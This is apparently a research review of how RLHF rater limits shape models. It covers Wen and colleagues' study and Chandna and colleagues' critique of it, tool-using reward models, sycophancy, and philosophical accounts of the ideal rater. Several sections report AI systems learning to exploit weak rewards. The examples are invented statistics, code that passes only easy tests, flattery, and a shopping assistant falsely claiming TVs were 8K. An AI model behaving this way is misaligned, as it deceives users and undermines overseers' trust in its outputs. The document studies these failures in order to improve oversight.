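| Reading, task-specific | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9%, 58.5% |
| Reading, general | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8%, 48.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3%, 45.7% |

The false positive rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in question difficulty does not explain the increase. In the first experiment, raters ended up doing worse than if they had tossed a coin.

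The raters worked at least as hard as before. Readers used their full three minutes in both cases, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds on average, up from 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Error rates rose for 71% to 90% of raters, depending on the experiment, so the result did not come from a few gullible people.

After training, the reading model produced more convincing made-up evidence, including statistics, and more consistent arguments for wrong answers. Before training, its arguments sometimes switched from one option to the other, which revealed the mistake. The trained programming model wrote code with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic. Raters who could not follow the code relied more on their tests. In one case, a wrong program passed all four tests that a rater wrote but only 26.8% of the full set.

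A model can produce the programming result without any skill at persuasion. Suppose 35 of a model's 100 programs are correct, and 20 of the 65 wrong ones pass the two simplest tests. A rater who runs only those tests accepts 55 programs, including 31% of the wrong ones. Suppose training then mainly removes errors that those tests catch, so that 36 programs are correct and 32 of the 64 wrong ones pass. The same rater now accepts 68 programs, including half of the wrong ones.

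Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on R*, using the correct answers for reading and the full test suite for programs. Correctness improved, and the false positive rate rose much less than under R_train. The reading model's explanations were often unconvincing, because training did not reward good explanations, and raters tended to choose "unsure". This control, which covered 160 of the 250 questions for each task, is good evidence that the weak reward, rather than reinforcement learning in general, made the wrong outputs harder to catch.

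### The missing story

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025) have since cast serious doubt on the reading result. For *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, they inspected the study's code, reran part of it, and found two problems that the original paper does not discuss.

First, the reward model scored each answer from the question, the two options and the model's argument, without the story. It therefore could not check whether a quotation was genuine or an answer correct, and could only learn what convincing arguments tend to look like.

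The second problem is that the model in training also saw very little of the story, because the code cut each one to a few hundred words. Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether the shortened stories still contained enough information to answer the question, and it judged that about 86% to 88% did not. A model that cannot work out the answer can raise its reward only by arguing better for a guess. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original training, the model chose the same option, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

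They then gave both models the full story. They also replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can read much longer texts, and had it reason before answering instead of afterwards. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during RLHF, whereas in the original study it had stayed at around 50%.

Wen and colleagues replied that the flaws were part of the design. In their view, the missing information represented a realistic limit on supervision, because people short of time cannot check every answer against a long text. The judges whose labels trained the task-specific reward model could not read the whole story either.

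The reply is partly convincing. Even with the story, raters with three minutes were wrong about 41% to 43% of the time before RLHF, so they were not far from guessing. But hurried raters and raters without the story make different errors. If hurried raters are right 57% of the time and their mistakes are mostly random, thousands of their labels still favour the correct answers. A reward model could learn from that pattern only if it had the story, however many labels it got. The earlier judges also had help that this reward model lacked, such as software-verified quotations.

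The reply is even weaker when applied to the model in training. Although raters' lack of time is a reason to expect poor labels, it doesn't justify withholding the story from the model. A developer would normally give a model the document it has to answer questions about.

### How much of the result holds up

Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three experiments, the reading experiment with the general reward model. They showed that the model can learn to be correct under better conditions, but because they hired no raters, they could not test whether its remaining wrong answers become more or less convincing to people.

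A control run by Chandna and colleagues also complicates the explanation. When they kept the newer model and the new prompts but removed the full story again, accuracy stayed close to chance and did not fall as it had in the original setup. They define reward hacking as training reward rising while correctness falls, so they count this result as the end of it. But Wen and colleagues worried mainly about approval rising without a gain in correctness. Accuracy near chance is compatible with that, and only human raters could have shown whether it happened.

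The reading experiments also provide little evidence about time limits in labelling. The people who judged arguments for the task-specific reward model had no time limit, and the general reward model learned from votes on a public website. The three-minute limit applied only to the raters who tested the finished models. No comparison group had longer, such as an hour, so we don't know how many of the invented statistics raters would have caught with more time.

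The programming experiment has held up better, because its reward came from how people actually tested code. Chandna and colleagues also found that its training setup cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited program length, which may have encouraged dense code that people find hard to read. These faults could have enlarged the effect, but they don't change the fact that a reward based on two easy tests can favor programs that fail harder ones. The averaging function that crashed on an empty list would have earned the full reward if its two simplest tests were [2, 4] and [5].

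These results suggest that models can learn to exploit the limits of a rating protocol when the reward has the same limits and the model has no easier way to score well. The 24-point increases for reading are a poor estimate of the effect in ordinary RLHF, because there the model can read the document. The 18-point increase for programs is more believable, but it comes from ten raters, one small model and a deliberately simple reward.

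### When raters see more than the reward model

Lang and colleagues' theorem concerns a rater who cannot see everything that matters. Giving raters better tools can create the opposite mismatch. A rater who searches the web may see enough, but the reward model usually receives only the prompt and the answer, so it has to predict a judgment that depended on pages missing from its input.

Two answers about the Forth Bridge might differ only in the opening year, with one giving 1887 and the other 1890. Raters who search for the date will accept only the second, which is correct. A reward model can learn to do the same if it already encodes the date. Otherwise, it has no basis for scoring the answers differently, and will score both using textual features that correlated with correct answers in its training data.

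Suppose half of a model's answers include citations, and raters who use search accurately label 80% of the answers with citations as correct, but only 60% of the others. A reward model that cannot check facts will learn to favour citations, even though every label was accurate. The language model then learns to add citations to every answer, which is easier than getting more facts right. The reward model now predicts that 80% of the answers are correct, but the true figure is still 70%.

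This can easily happen with citations. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that only checking can distinguish an answer that is sourced from one that just looks sourced, and that preference labelling usually skips this laborious step. In the example above, the raters did check, but the reward model could not.

In current projects, raters use tools that the reward models lack. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a protocol that required raters to check facts with a search engine and have an AI model run any code whose correctness was in question. Raters could also consult AI assistants but had to make the final decision themselves. AI models then labelled far more pairs of answers, using similar human-labelled pairs as examples. The finished reward models learned from 26 million pairs and score an answer from the text alone.

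On a benchmark of objectively correct and incorrect answers, the score rose from 68.3 for the smallest Qwen-based model to 75.1 for the largest, which has about 13 times as many parameters. One likely reason is that larger models store more facts and can carry out more reasoning, so they can reproduce more of what raters found with tools. Greater size will help least with recent events, obscure people and programs whose behaviour is hard to predict, which are also the cases where raters most need to search or run code.

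Raters for *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) were encouraged but not required to search the web, and they could not use AI tools. If some searched and others didn't, a reward model trained on their preferences would have to predict both kinds of judgment without an input indicating which kind each one was.

Fresh labels help limit the damage. If raters look up the facts in the new, citation-heavy answers, they will reject 30% of them, and a reward model retrained on those labels will learn that citations no longer predict correctness. Liu and colleagues did something similar when they repeatedly looked for pairs that their reward model got wrong and collected more labels for similar pairs. The reward model still cannot check facts, though, so it may start relying on another surface feature.

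### Giving the reward model tools

A more direct remedy is to let the reward model look things up. Findeis and colleagues found that tools can help AI judges with long factual answers. In *OpenReward*, Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model that can search Wikipedia, scientific papers and medical literature before it chooses between two answers. They produced 27,000 training pairs without human raters. An AI model answered each question once with a reference document and once without, and they treated the answer written with the document as the better one.

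On new pairs made the same way, OpenReward chose the "better" answer 91.3% of the time. A reward model of the same size, further trained on the same pairs but without search, chose it 68.0% of the time. However, the gold label records which answer was based on a document, and a reward model that can search similar documents is well placed to detect that, whether or not the document is accurate.

Hu and colleagues also had to train the reward model to use its tools properly. When they rewarded only correct verdicts, it searched less and guessed more. When they rewarded suitable searches even if the verdict was wrong, it searched far too much. Rewarding searches only when the final verdict was correct solved the problem. Paying human raters for each search could also encourage pointless searches.

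Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reward Modeling*, kept an ordinary reward model based on human preferences and added the results of separate checks to its score. One check compares the facts on which two answers differ. Another writes and runs short Python scripts to see whether an answer followed instructions such as a word limit. Their reward is

r = preference score + factual score + instruction score

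where each check counts only if it applies to the question. By default, the factual check relies on an AI model's memory. Connecting it to Google lowered overall accuracy slightly, from 72.5% to 70.3% in the stronger version, perhaps because the search results contained irrelevant material. Search can therefore mislead a reward model as it can a human rater.

Both teams then trained language models with direct preference optimisation, which uses pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The table gives accuracy for a 7-billion-parameter model in each study.

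| Study and test | Before this training | Reward without tools or checks | Reward with tools or checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues, trivia questions | 54.8% | 51.6% | 55.3% |
| Peng and colleagues, common misconceptions | 39.5% | 44.4% | 48.5% |
| Peng and colleagues, following instructions | 43.3% | 52.7% | 58.2% |
| Hu and colleagues, trivia questions | 50.2% | 51.5% | 50.1% |
| Hu and colleagues, common misconceptions | 39.0% | 41.0% | 43.3% |
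| Hu and colleagues, advanced knowledge | 48.6% | 48.8% | 50.6% |

In Peng and colleagues' study, training on preferences alone made the model worse at trivia, and adding the checks prevented this. That would be expected if the preference score rewarded style even when it made answers somewhat less accurate. The results were more mixed when the training answers came from other models instead of the model being trained. The checks still helped with trivia, but training on the preference score alone gave slightly better results on common misconceptions.

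Hu and colleagues' gains are smaller, and search did not help with trivia. Their two reward models also appear to have been trained on different data, so search may not explain the whole difference. The gain in following instructions is the clearest evidence that a tool helps, since a script can count words reliably. But in that case an automatic check replaced a human judgment, and the experiment did not compare labels from people with and without tools.

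A direct comparison would need four reward models. Raters would label the same pairs with and without search, and each set of labels would train one reward model that can search and another that cannot. If labels made with search helped only the reward model that can search, a developer who bought better tools for raters alone would waste much of the money.

### Labels before and after the outcome

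*RLHS* made a closer comparison using simulated raters. It trained shopping assistants on two sets of preferences, one given right after the conversation and the other after the rater had seen a simulated outcome of the purchase. The assistant could see a table of each product's features, but the customer had to ask about them. Llama 3.1 70B, a larger AI model, played both the customer and the rater.

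A purchase that failed to meet the customer's requirement had a value of −1, and buying nothing had a value of 0. A suitable purchase had a positive value, up to 1 for the cheapest suitable product. During training on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose while the true value fell below zero, so customers would have done better on average to buy nothing. In one example, the assistant claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. Training on ratings given after the outcome raised the true value, and the assistant then said that none of the televisions met the requirement.

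The assistant could influence what the customer expected but not the simulated outcome, which came from the product table. An independent web search protects raters in the same way, as long as the model does not choose the pages. The simulation is an unusually favourable case because every product had a known list of features that determined the outcome, while many questions that people ask a chatbot have no such list. The researchers also ran a study with human participants, in which the assistant trained on later ratings left people better off and more satisfied.

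*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found a similar split between ratings and honesty. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's responses got the top satisfaction rating. In the shopping test, empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and technically true but misleading statements all became more common. The test compared the model before and after training, so it does not show how much improving the labels would have helped.

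### Quick approval from users

Ordinary users often check an answer even less than paid raters do before rating it, and many have no reason to check at all. Chandna and colleagues see an important difference between feedback from users and feedback from paid raters. They doubt that the reading experiment shows much about training on paid raters' labels, but they accept that training on users' feedback has already led commercial systems to mislead people.

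Flattery is one way to win such approval. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, in April 2025 because the model had become so flattering that it was unreliable. The paper also describes earlier work by Sharma and colleagues, who found that people rating Anthropic's models were more likely to prefer responses that matched a user's beliefs. Training language models to score well on models of those preferences sometimes made their answers less truthful. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses when this kind of bias in the preference data carries over into the reward and then into the model's behaviour.

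Better tools would correct only some of this. A rater who uses a search engine to find the right date for a bridge may stop preferring the answer that agreed with the user's wrong one. But a search engine cannot show that a business plan or a poem is worse than the chatbot claimed. To judge those, a rater needs some distance from the person receiving the praise, or enough time to see how the advice turns out.

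## Which rater should an alignment target name?

An alignment target describes the behaviour that developers want training to produce. "Do what humans would approve of" is incomplete until the developer specifies which humans, what they know and how long they have to think. Suppose a chatbot praises a weak business plan. The plan's owner approves today, an accountant who works through the figures does not, and the owner may agree with the accountant a year later. Training toward each of these judgments would produce a different model.

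The four main candidates are users as they are, paid raters with the tools users will have, experts with every tool and no time limit, and an idealised person who has learned and thought far more than anyone could in practice.

### Users, and raters equipped like them

The best argument for naming users as they are is that they know why they asked and have to live with the answer. *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good* describes a related intuition, that the goals we use to judge a person's life should not be completely alien to that person's own. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), which explains the company's published rules for its models, adds a political reason. If OpenAI trained models to obey only the instructions it thought good for society, the company would be deciding moral questions for a very large number of people.

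But people often want things because of a mistake. In *Subjectivism and Idealization*, Sobel (2009) describes a woman who desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart, unaware that they are incompatible. People can also fail to want what they would enjoy, such as pineapple they have never tasted. And training on user approval can reward flattery, as seems to have happened with the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew.

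Paid raters who have the same tools and time as users can predict how well a model will serve people in practice. If users will run a program, raters should run it too. If users will read an answer on a phone without its sources, a rater who has the sources open may not notice that the answer is confusing without them.

These raters share users' blind spots, so their labels are safer as a measurement than as a reward. Suppose they accept 80 of 100 answers, and experts then find errors in 15 of those 80. The developer learns that users would miss the errors in about 15 of the 100 answers. But a model trained on the same raters' approval would earn full reward for all 15.

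### Experts with every tool

Experts with unlimited time would catch most of those errors, which is why Wen and colleagues used readers without a time limit as their standard of correctness. An earlier philosophical version of this idea is John Stuart Mill's test of competent judges. As Sobel summarises it, if a person fully acquainted with two options prefers one, moral considerations aside, that option is better for the person.

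In Mill's test, the judge is also the person who benefits. An expert rater judges on behalf of someone else. The rater may reject an answer because of a fact the user doesn't know or a value the user doesn't share, and we can't tell which from the label alone.

### Approval after reflection

The AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed a target that moderately extends the rater's thinking time. His approval-directed agent estimates how highly a particular person, the overseer, would rate each possible action after considering it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. "At length" could mean a few hours at a desk under normal conditions. Much longer reflection might change the overseer's priorities unpredictably.

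The overseer doesn't have to know everything, either. Suppose an AI must choose between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. To reward the right choice, the overseer only has to judge which box is more likely to contain the diamond, using at least as much thought as the AI and at least the same evidence. The tools the overseer needs therefore depend on the model. As models learn more, overseers will need AI assistants to keep up, which brings back the risk of over-reliance.

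This approach limits the AI to acting on ideas that look good to the overseer. In chess, the AI would play the moves the overseer thinks are good, even if it could find better ones.

An overseer who knows more than the AI can also cause trouble, even with accurate labels. Suppose the AI can take a detour or drive across a bridge that it thinks has a 1% chance of collapsing. The overseer knows whether the bridge will hold, and always rates the better action 1 and the other 0. Crossing then has an expected rating of 0.99 and the detour 0.01, so the AI crosses. If the overseer instead rates a safe crossing at 1, the detour at 0.995 and a collapse at 0, the detour has the higher expected rating. An expert who labels risky advice only "correct" or "incorrect" can therefore teach a model to ignore how bad a mistake would be.

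David Lindner discussed a later, related idea on the podcast AXRP (2025). At each step, the AI receives one reward for the outcome and another based on people's judgment of how sensible the action is in the long term. Early steps in a plan often have no outcome yet, so their reward comes mainly from people's approval.

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, proposed a far more ambitious standard for a superintelligent AI. The standard is humanity's coherent extrapolated volition, which is what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished to be and had matured further together, to the extent that their wishes then agreed. He illustrates volition with a diamond in one of two boxes. Fred asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it, but it is in box B. Yudkowsky calls taking box A Fred's decision and having box B his volition.

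Yudkowsky classifies such a judgment by its distance from the person's present one. The distance is short if the person would readily agree once someone explained the judgment, medium if they would need long education and argument, and long if they would find it incomprehensible. He thinks that people helping others should usually keep to the short distance, and that if the person has heard the argument and still disagrees, the helpers should accept that. He makes an exception for an AI powerful enough to grant a fatal wish, but even then he gives the distant judgment more weight in ruling out actions than in requiring them.

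The philosopher Peter Railton developed a similar standard for one person's good in *Moral Realism* (1986). He imagines A+, a version of a person, A, who has complete and vivid knowledge of himself and his situation and reasons perfectly about means and ends. In Railton's view, what is good for A is what A+ would want A to want, which may differ from what A+ wants for himself. In his example, Lonnie feels ill in a foreign country and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie-Plus knows that Lonnie is dehydrated, that milk would make this worse and that clear fluids would help, so he would want Lonnie to want clear fluids.

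According to Railton, clear fluids are good for Lonnie because of facts about his body and circumstances, and Lonnie-Plus's advice only reflects those facts. An expert's label about a program or a drug interaction is similar, because the expert's opinion doesn't make the answer right.

### Objections to the fully informed self

Sobel (1994) argued in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* that this approach is unworkable because nobody could know what every possible life would be like. In one of his examples, someone who has experienced many of a person's possible first kisses can no longer experience another as a first kiss. *Against utilitarianism*, an outline of the debate by the writer gwern, describes two ways around this. The adviser could live the lives one after another, but memories of the earlier ones would change the later ones. Or the adviser could forget each life before starting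 the next, but would then judge each with incomplete information, and the judgments might conflict.

Connie Rosati raised two objections, which Norlin (1995) explains in a review of her paper. First, a person may not care what their informed self wants. For example, an adviser needs empathy to understand how it hurts friends to hear their faults listed, but a person without empathy may be unmoved by the resulting advice. Second, the adviser may have no stable point of view. The adviser must fully appreciate both a life of sympathy and a life of obtuseness to compare them, and someone that changeable might have no personality of their own on which to base a preference.

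Some replies reject the demand for perfection. According to *Against utilitarianism*, Sobel's argument works only if the adviser must never err, a test any ethical system would fail. It also cites Stephen Campbell, who compares lives in pairs and accepts a rough ranking, as people do when comparing ice cream. Beaulieu (1997) replies to Rosati that a person's ideals are part of their motivations, so an informed self can take them into account. Sarch (2010) rejects the premise that something can be good for people only if they can care about it.

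David Enoch asks why anyone who bases a person's good on that person's desires should prefer improved desires to actual ones. He compares desires to a watch. A new battery can make a watch more accurate only because the watch's reading does not determine the time. Sobel replies that someone with a false picture of an option desires it as they imagine it, not as it is. In a careful ice cream test, for example, tasters might clean their palates between samples and try the flavours in varying orders. These steps give them a more accurate impression of each flavour, without anyone having to know in advance which one they will like best.

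### Which objections apply to an hour and a browser

Norlin points out that Rosati's arguments are about full information and may not apply to an account based on what a person is capable of knowing. A rater with an hour and a browser is even further from full information, and can check a date without having to experience two different lives.

Smaller versions of the problem remain. A physicist cannot read an introduction to physics as a beginner would, and may approve of an explanation that beginners can't follow. Similarly, a rater who has already heard a joke cannot react to it as a first-time listener would.

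Rosati's worry about an alien adviser applies to any expert who cares about different things from the user. Railton warned that giving people information can change the interests one is trying to measure. He also recognised that his account would be less definite if the order in which people learned things affected what they ended up wanting. The same difficulty may arise when a rater reads a critique before an essay.

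To separate good advice from imposition, Shemmer (2011) proposes in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* that an informed self should give only advice that it could, in principle, justify to the actual person. If someone is about to drink petrol, thinking it is gin, the informed self can easily justify advising against it, because the person already wants to stay alive. The case is different if the informed self has tasted vanilla ice cream and loves it, while the actual person has only ever had chocolate. Shemmer argues that advice to want vanilla cannot be justified in the same way, because it serves no goal the person already has. He treats this as a problem for the theory, since most of us would think the better ice cream was good for the person.

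Shemmer's distinction is a useful test for changes to labels. A change is a correction if it is based on something the user already wants, but it replaces the user's preference if it is based only on what the rater wants. The vanilla case falls between the two, and the natural solution is to let the user taste the vanilla.

### When the question is wrong

More information won't help if raters are answering a different question from the one the developer cares about. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) compared two ways to find out whether something breaks a rule. They invented a dress code, a school meal policy, a rule about dogs in apartment buildings and a policy for online comments. Each rule banned three features, such as high sugar content in a meal.

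One group of crowd workers marked which of three features each item had, without seeing the rule. The researchers counted an item as a violation if a worker marked any of the features. Another group saw the rule, judged whether each item broke it, and then marked the features that justified their verdict. For each rule, 20 people in each group labeled each of 2,000 items.

Logically, the two methods should give the same result, but the first produced more violations under all four rules. The average gap was 15 to 20 percentage points for meals and dogs, and under 8 points for clothing and comments. The difference between the groups was statistically significant for 38% of the meals. People seemed to give items the benefit of the doubt when judging violations, perhaps because a false accusation is more likely to harm someone than a wrong description is.

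The researchers then told a third group why they were marking features, for example to decide whether a meal was "healthy and wholesome", but this did not close the gap. The group received no other extra context, so the experiment did not test whether better evidence about the items would have helped.

But better evidence might not, because a rater can use different thresholds for the two questions. Suppose a laboratory finds that a meal contains 30 grams of sugar. A rater may call anything above 25 grams "high" but fail a school only above 35 grams. The rater then answers the two questions differently despite knowing exactly how much sugar the meal contains.

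Models trained on the feature labels also found too many violations. On average, using these labels reduced accuracy as much as adding 20% to 40% random errors to the training labels. Balagopalan and colleagues used the direct verdicts as the standard because they wanted to reproduce human judgments of violations. They leave open whether people should judge the facts first or the violation first.

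### What information and discussion change

Deliberative polls measure what people think after learning about an issue and discussing it. The political scientist James Fishkin developed the method. Organisers survey a random sample of the public, give participants balanced briefing materials, bring them together for moderated discussions and questions to experts, and then repeat the survey. In America in One Room, a 2019 experiment, more than 500 American voters spent a long weekend discussing five major issues. Compared with a control group that did not attend, their policy views changed considerably, and the two parties' supporters moved closer together.

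These results show that the opinions people give in a quick survey may change after a weekend of discussion, but not that the later opinions are correct. Participants received information, heard experts answer questions and met people who disagreed with them, so we can't tell from the overall change which of these mattered. The organisers also chose the briefing materials and the experts, and a different choice might have changed opinions differently. The same questions would arise if raters discussed an output before labelling it.

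### A program, medical advice, a joke and an essay

The table applies the test to four outputs that a user at first approves of.

| Output | A change of label that corrects a mistake | A change that replaces the user's preference |
|---|---|---|
| A program for a one-off task | It crashes on the user's own data | It works, but an expert dislikes its style |
| Medical advice | It recommends ibuprofen to someone taking warfarin, a blood thinner | It respects a patient's choice of comfort over a longer life, but the doctor would choose otherwise |
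| A joke for a wedding speech | One word is a slur that the user did not recognise | A comedian has heard it too often |
| An essay in favour of a congestion charge | It contains an invented statistic | The rater opposes the charge |

The program is closest to Enoch's watch, because whether code crashes doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. More tests and time generally make the label more accurate. But the user still decides what the program is for. An expert might object that messy code will be hard to maintain. That objection is a correction if the user plans to keep the program for years, but not if they will delete it tomorrow.

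In the medical case, taking ibuprofen with warfarin increases the risk of serious bleeding, which the patient presumably wants to avoid, so an expert should overrule a satisfied user. When a patient is choosing between comfort and a longer life, an expert can describe the side effects of treatment, and this may change the patient's mind. But the expert has no special knowledge of how much a month of life is worth to that patient.

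Extra tools and time help least with the joke. *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* argues that what matters about a life is how you feel about it while you are leading it. Similarly, a joke should be judged by how the audience feels on hearing it. Ratings made after an hour of analysis would mostly measure how well the joke holds up under analysis. The best raters would be people like the wedding guests, hearing the joke once, with a separate check for anything the speaker would regret.

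The essay is the hardest case, because a single label can combine three judgments: whether its claims are true, whether it argues well, and whether the policy is good. The user asked for an argument for one side, so only the first two bear on whether the model did its job. If the user reads the evidence and turns against the congestion charge, the essay is no worse written. Naming "experts" as the raters would not settle whether the policy is good. Economists, shopkeepers and bus passengers may agree on the effects of a charge but disagree about who should bear the cost, so choosing the panel would partly decide the answer.

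### Separate labels for truth and liking

No single rater suits all four cases, so a developer could collect separate labels, with experts judging truth and users judging what they like. Suppose an expert finds answer A correct and answer B wrong, while users like B's prose better by 0.3. The two labels could be combined as

score = w × truth + liking

where truth is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Answer A wins if the weight w is more than 0.3. When a rater gives one overall label, the weight exists only in that rater's head and may vary from one rater to the next. Separate labels require the developer to choose it openly, and allow a higher weight for drug doses than for limericks. Peng and colleagues' reward, which added a factual score to a preference score, had a similar form.

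The developer could instead reject any answer that contains a dangerous error, however much people liked it. Otherwise, an answer that recommends a fatal dose could still be accepted if people liked it enough.

However, a patient may like a reassuring answer only because they believe it. The developer could tell the patient what the expert found and then ask again. If the label changes, it still reflects the patient's preferences, because the expert has supplied only facts. The same method handles the vanilla case, since the user tries the unfamiliar option before choosing.

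This method would work only if the expert's presentation did not steer users' choices. In Schroeder and colleagues' study, raters moved toward the labels GPT-4 suggested, so it would be safer to show users the evidence than a recommended verdict. First reactions should be collected before users see the evidence, or from a separate group, because nobody can give a first reaction after seeing it.

### What developers' published targets name

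OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* describes the company's goal as models that are useful, safe and aligned with the needs of users and developers. In the Model Spec, OpenAI pursues this goal mainly through rules about behaviour, not by naming an ideal rater. Some rules are fixed, while others are defaults that people can change. A user can shift the model's tone without explicitly asking, but can override truthfulness and objectivity only with an explicit instruction. The Spec therefore treats truth and style differently, much as separate labels for each would.

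The company also gives an example about replacing users' preferences, in which a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company and the model should write it. The company counts a response that first asks the user to justify the ethics of the business as a violation, although many thoughtful raters might prefer that response.

Other parts of the Spec go beyond what the user wants in the moment. OpenAI promises to optimise responses for users' benefit, not for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit them. *Enterprise Sycophancy* (2026) quotes the February 2025 version, which says the assistant may politely push back when a request conflicts with the user's best interests. But the terms "benefit" and "best interests" don't specify whether the judge is the user now, the user after learning the facts, or an expert.

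Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, comes closer to naming a reflective judge. One of its tests for acceptable reliance on Claude is whether users would endorse that reliance on reflection. This idealises the judge only modestly, since the judge is still the user, and a developer could approximate the user's reflective judgement by asking again some weeks later.

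OpenAI argues that more intelligent models will still need written rules, because intelligence alone does not determine how to trade off values. Staff from across the company approve the final changes to the Spec, drawing partly on public feedback. So on contested questions of value, the humans whose approval counts are largely OpenAI's staff.

Even with a published rule, a developer still has to choose what to ask raters, and similar questions can produce different labels. For example, the developer could ask "Does this reply contain unearned praise?" or "Does this reply break the rule against sycophancy?" If raters treat replies as Balagopalan and colleagues' participants treated school meals, they will report more violations when asked the first question, and a model trained on those labels may become colder than the rule requires.

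## What to report about raters' tools

Whichever raters a developer chooses, other people can interpret the labels only if they know which tools the raters had, which ones they used and how long they took. None of the four projects compared below discloses all three.

### What four projects disclosed

The table draws on four projects' printed instructions and their accounts of the raters. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI collected labels for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. *HelpSteer3-Preference*, from Nvidia, and Skywork-Reward-V2, from Liu and colleagues, are more recent collections of preferences. In *RideWay* (2026), a test of ride-booking agents, Han, Fang and colleagues had people compare two conversations in which an AI agent successfully booked the same ride and choose the more efficient one.

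| | InstructGPT | *HelpSteer3-Preference* | Liu and colleagues | *RideWay* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | No rule | Encouraged | Required for checking facts | No rule |
| Running code | No rule | No rule | Raters have an AI model run it | Not applicable |
| AI assistants | No rule | Banned | Allowed, but the rater makes the final decision | No rule |
| Time per item | No figure | No figure | 10 seconds to 5 minutes | No figure |
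| Pay | No rate, but 17 of 19 surveyed raters called it fair | Factors that affect pay, but no rate | Cost of $0.10 to $0.70 per pair | Salaried staff |
| Tools actually used | No figure | No figure | No figure | No figure |

The last row is the most serious gap, because raters who were allowed to search may not have done so. In the Nvidia project, raters had to keep fact-checking links out of their written justifications, which removed the easiest evidence of who had searched. The guidelines also don't specify whether raters should run code, although almost 9,000 of the pairs are about programming.

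Nvidia's method of combining labels could remove the labels of raters who searched. Nvidia collected three to five labels per pair on a scale from −3 to 3 and kept the three that agreed most. If four raters only read the answers and choose +2, while a fifth searches, finds an error and chooses −2, this method discards the fifth label. Nvidia calculated its reported agreement, a weighted kappa of 0.89, from only the labels it kept.

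Liu and colleagues give the fullest account of raters' tools and name the AI models that raters could consult. They also report that, for many objective questions, an AI model marked each answer correct or incorrect in advance so that raters didn't have to consult one themselves. Raters still read the answers, and the team counts the results as human annotation. But raters in other experiments often accepted an AI's verdict, so some of these labels may be closer to an AI judge's than to a human's.

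RideWay reports that raters could see the full conversations, the user's situation and the criteria for success, but not the models' names or the number of steps each model took. Han and colleagues also give the raters' ages, education and sex ratio, but not how long a comparison took.

OpenAI's interface timed its raters, since a screenshot shows a clock at 5 minutes 39 seconds, but the paper's appendix on labelling gives no typical time. The appendix does report that raters put helpfulness first when they labelled training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. Pooling the two sets of labels would therefore mix two constructs.

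Readers learn little about raters' tools from a general description of the work. The Claude Sonnet 5 system card, for example, states that crowd workers do preference selection, which they could do with or without a search engine.

An hourly wage also doesn't show how much time raters had for each item. For *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models* (2026), people who gave numerical preferences between pieces of code earned €14 an hour, and people who annotated the reasons for a preference earned about €15. Pilot studies suggested that the first group would finish about 90 pairs an hour, or one every 40 seconds, and the second about 6, or one every ten minutes.

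Wages can also vary within a dataset. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), which had lawyers assess legal work, recruited annotators typically earned $100 to $150 an hour, while volunteers from law firms earned nothing extra. They could spread the work over several sittings, so the time between opening and submitting a task could include overnight breaks.

### Two rules about AI summaries

A short description of the tools can hide an important difference. Two 2026 papers had people answer questions by searching the web and banned chatbots, so both could truthfully report that people "used web search but not chatbots". But *GISA* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) told annotators to ignore the AI summaries that Google sometimes puts above its results, while *Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions* (Alazraki, Shen and colleagues, 2026) let annotators take the answer straight from such a summary.

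Each rule suited its study's purpose. Zhu and colleagues wanted to record how people search by themselves, to compare them with AI agents. Alazraki and colleagues wanted to measure how hard each question was by the shortest time in which a skilled person could find the answer. A rater who checks a claim searches in the same way as the people in these studies, though neither team was collecting ratings.

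Whether annotators may use the summary affects the data. One sample question that Alazraki and colleagues gave annotators, whether *Titanic* or *Clueless* came out first, had a time of 17 seconds. Someone who had to skip the summary and open two pages might take 45 seconds, which would move the question up a difficulty class because the boundary is at 30 seconds. The annotators' times agreed closely (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.86), so the measurement is reliable under this rule, but people under the other rule might not produce the same times.

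Alazraki and colleagues' summary of their procedure is stricter than the instructions they gave annotators. According to the summary, annotators refrained from using language models, but the instructions allowed them to read text that a language model had written. *HelpSteer3-Preference* has a similar mismatch. Its main text bans AI tools, but its printed guidelines ban only copying AI-generated content, so a rater could reasonably conclude that asking a chatbot was fine as long as the written justification was original. Developers should therefore publish the instructions word for word, along with any summary.

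### AI use that raters don't report

Raters may use AI even when it is clearly banned. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to summarise research abstracts. They estimated from keystrokes and a classifier trained to recognise AI text that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) reports that in later work by Veselovsky and others, up to 24% of participants still used one after being asked not to.

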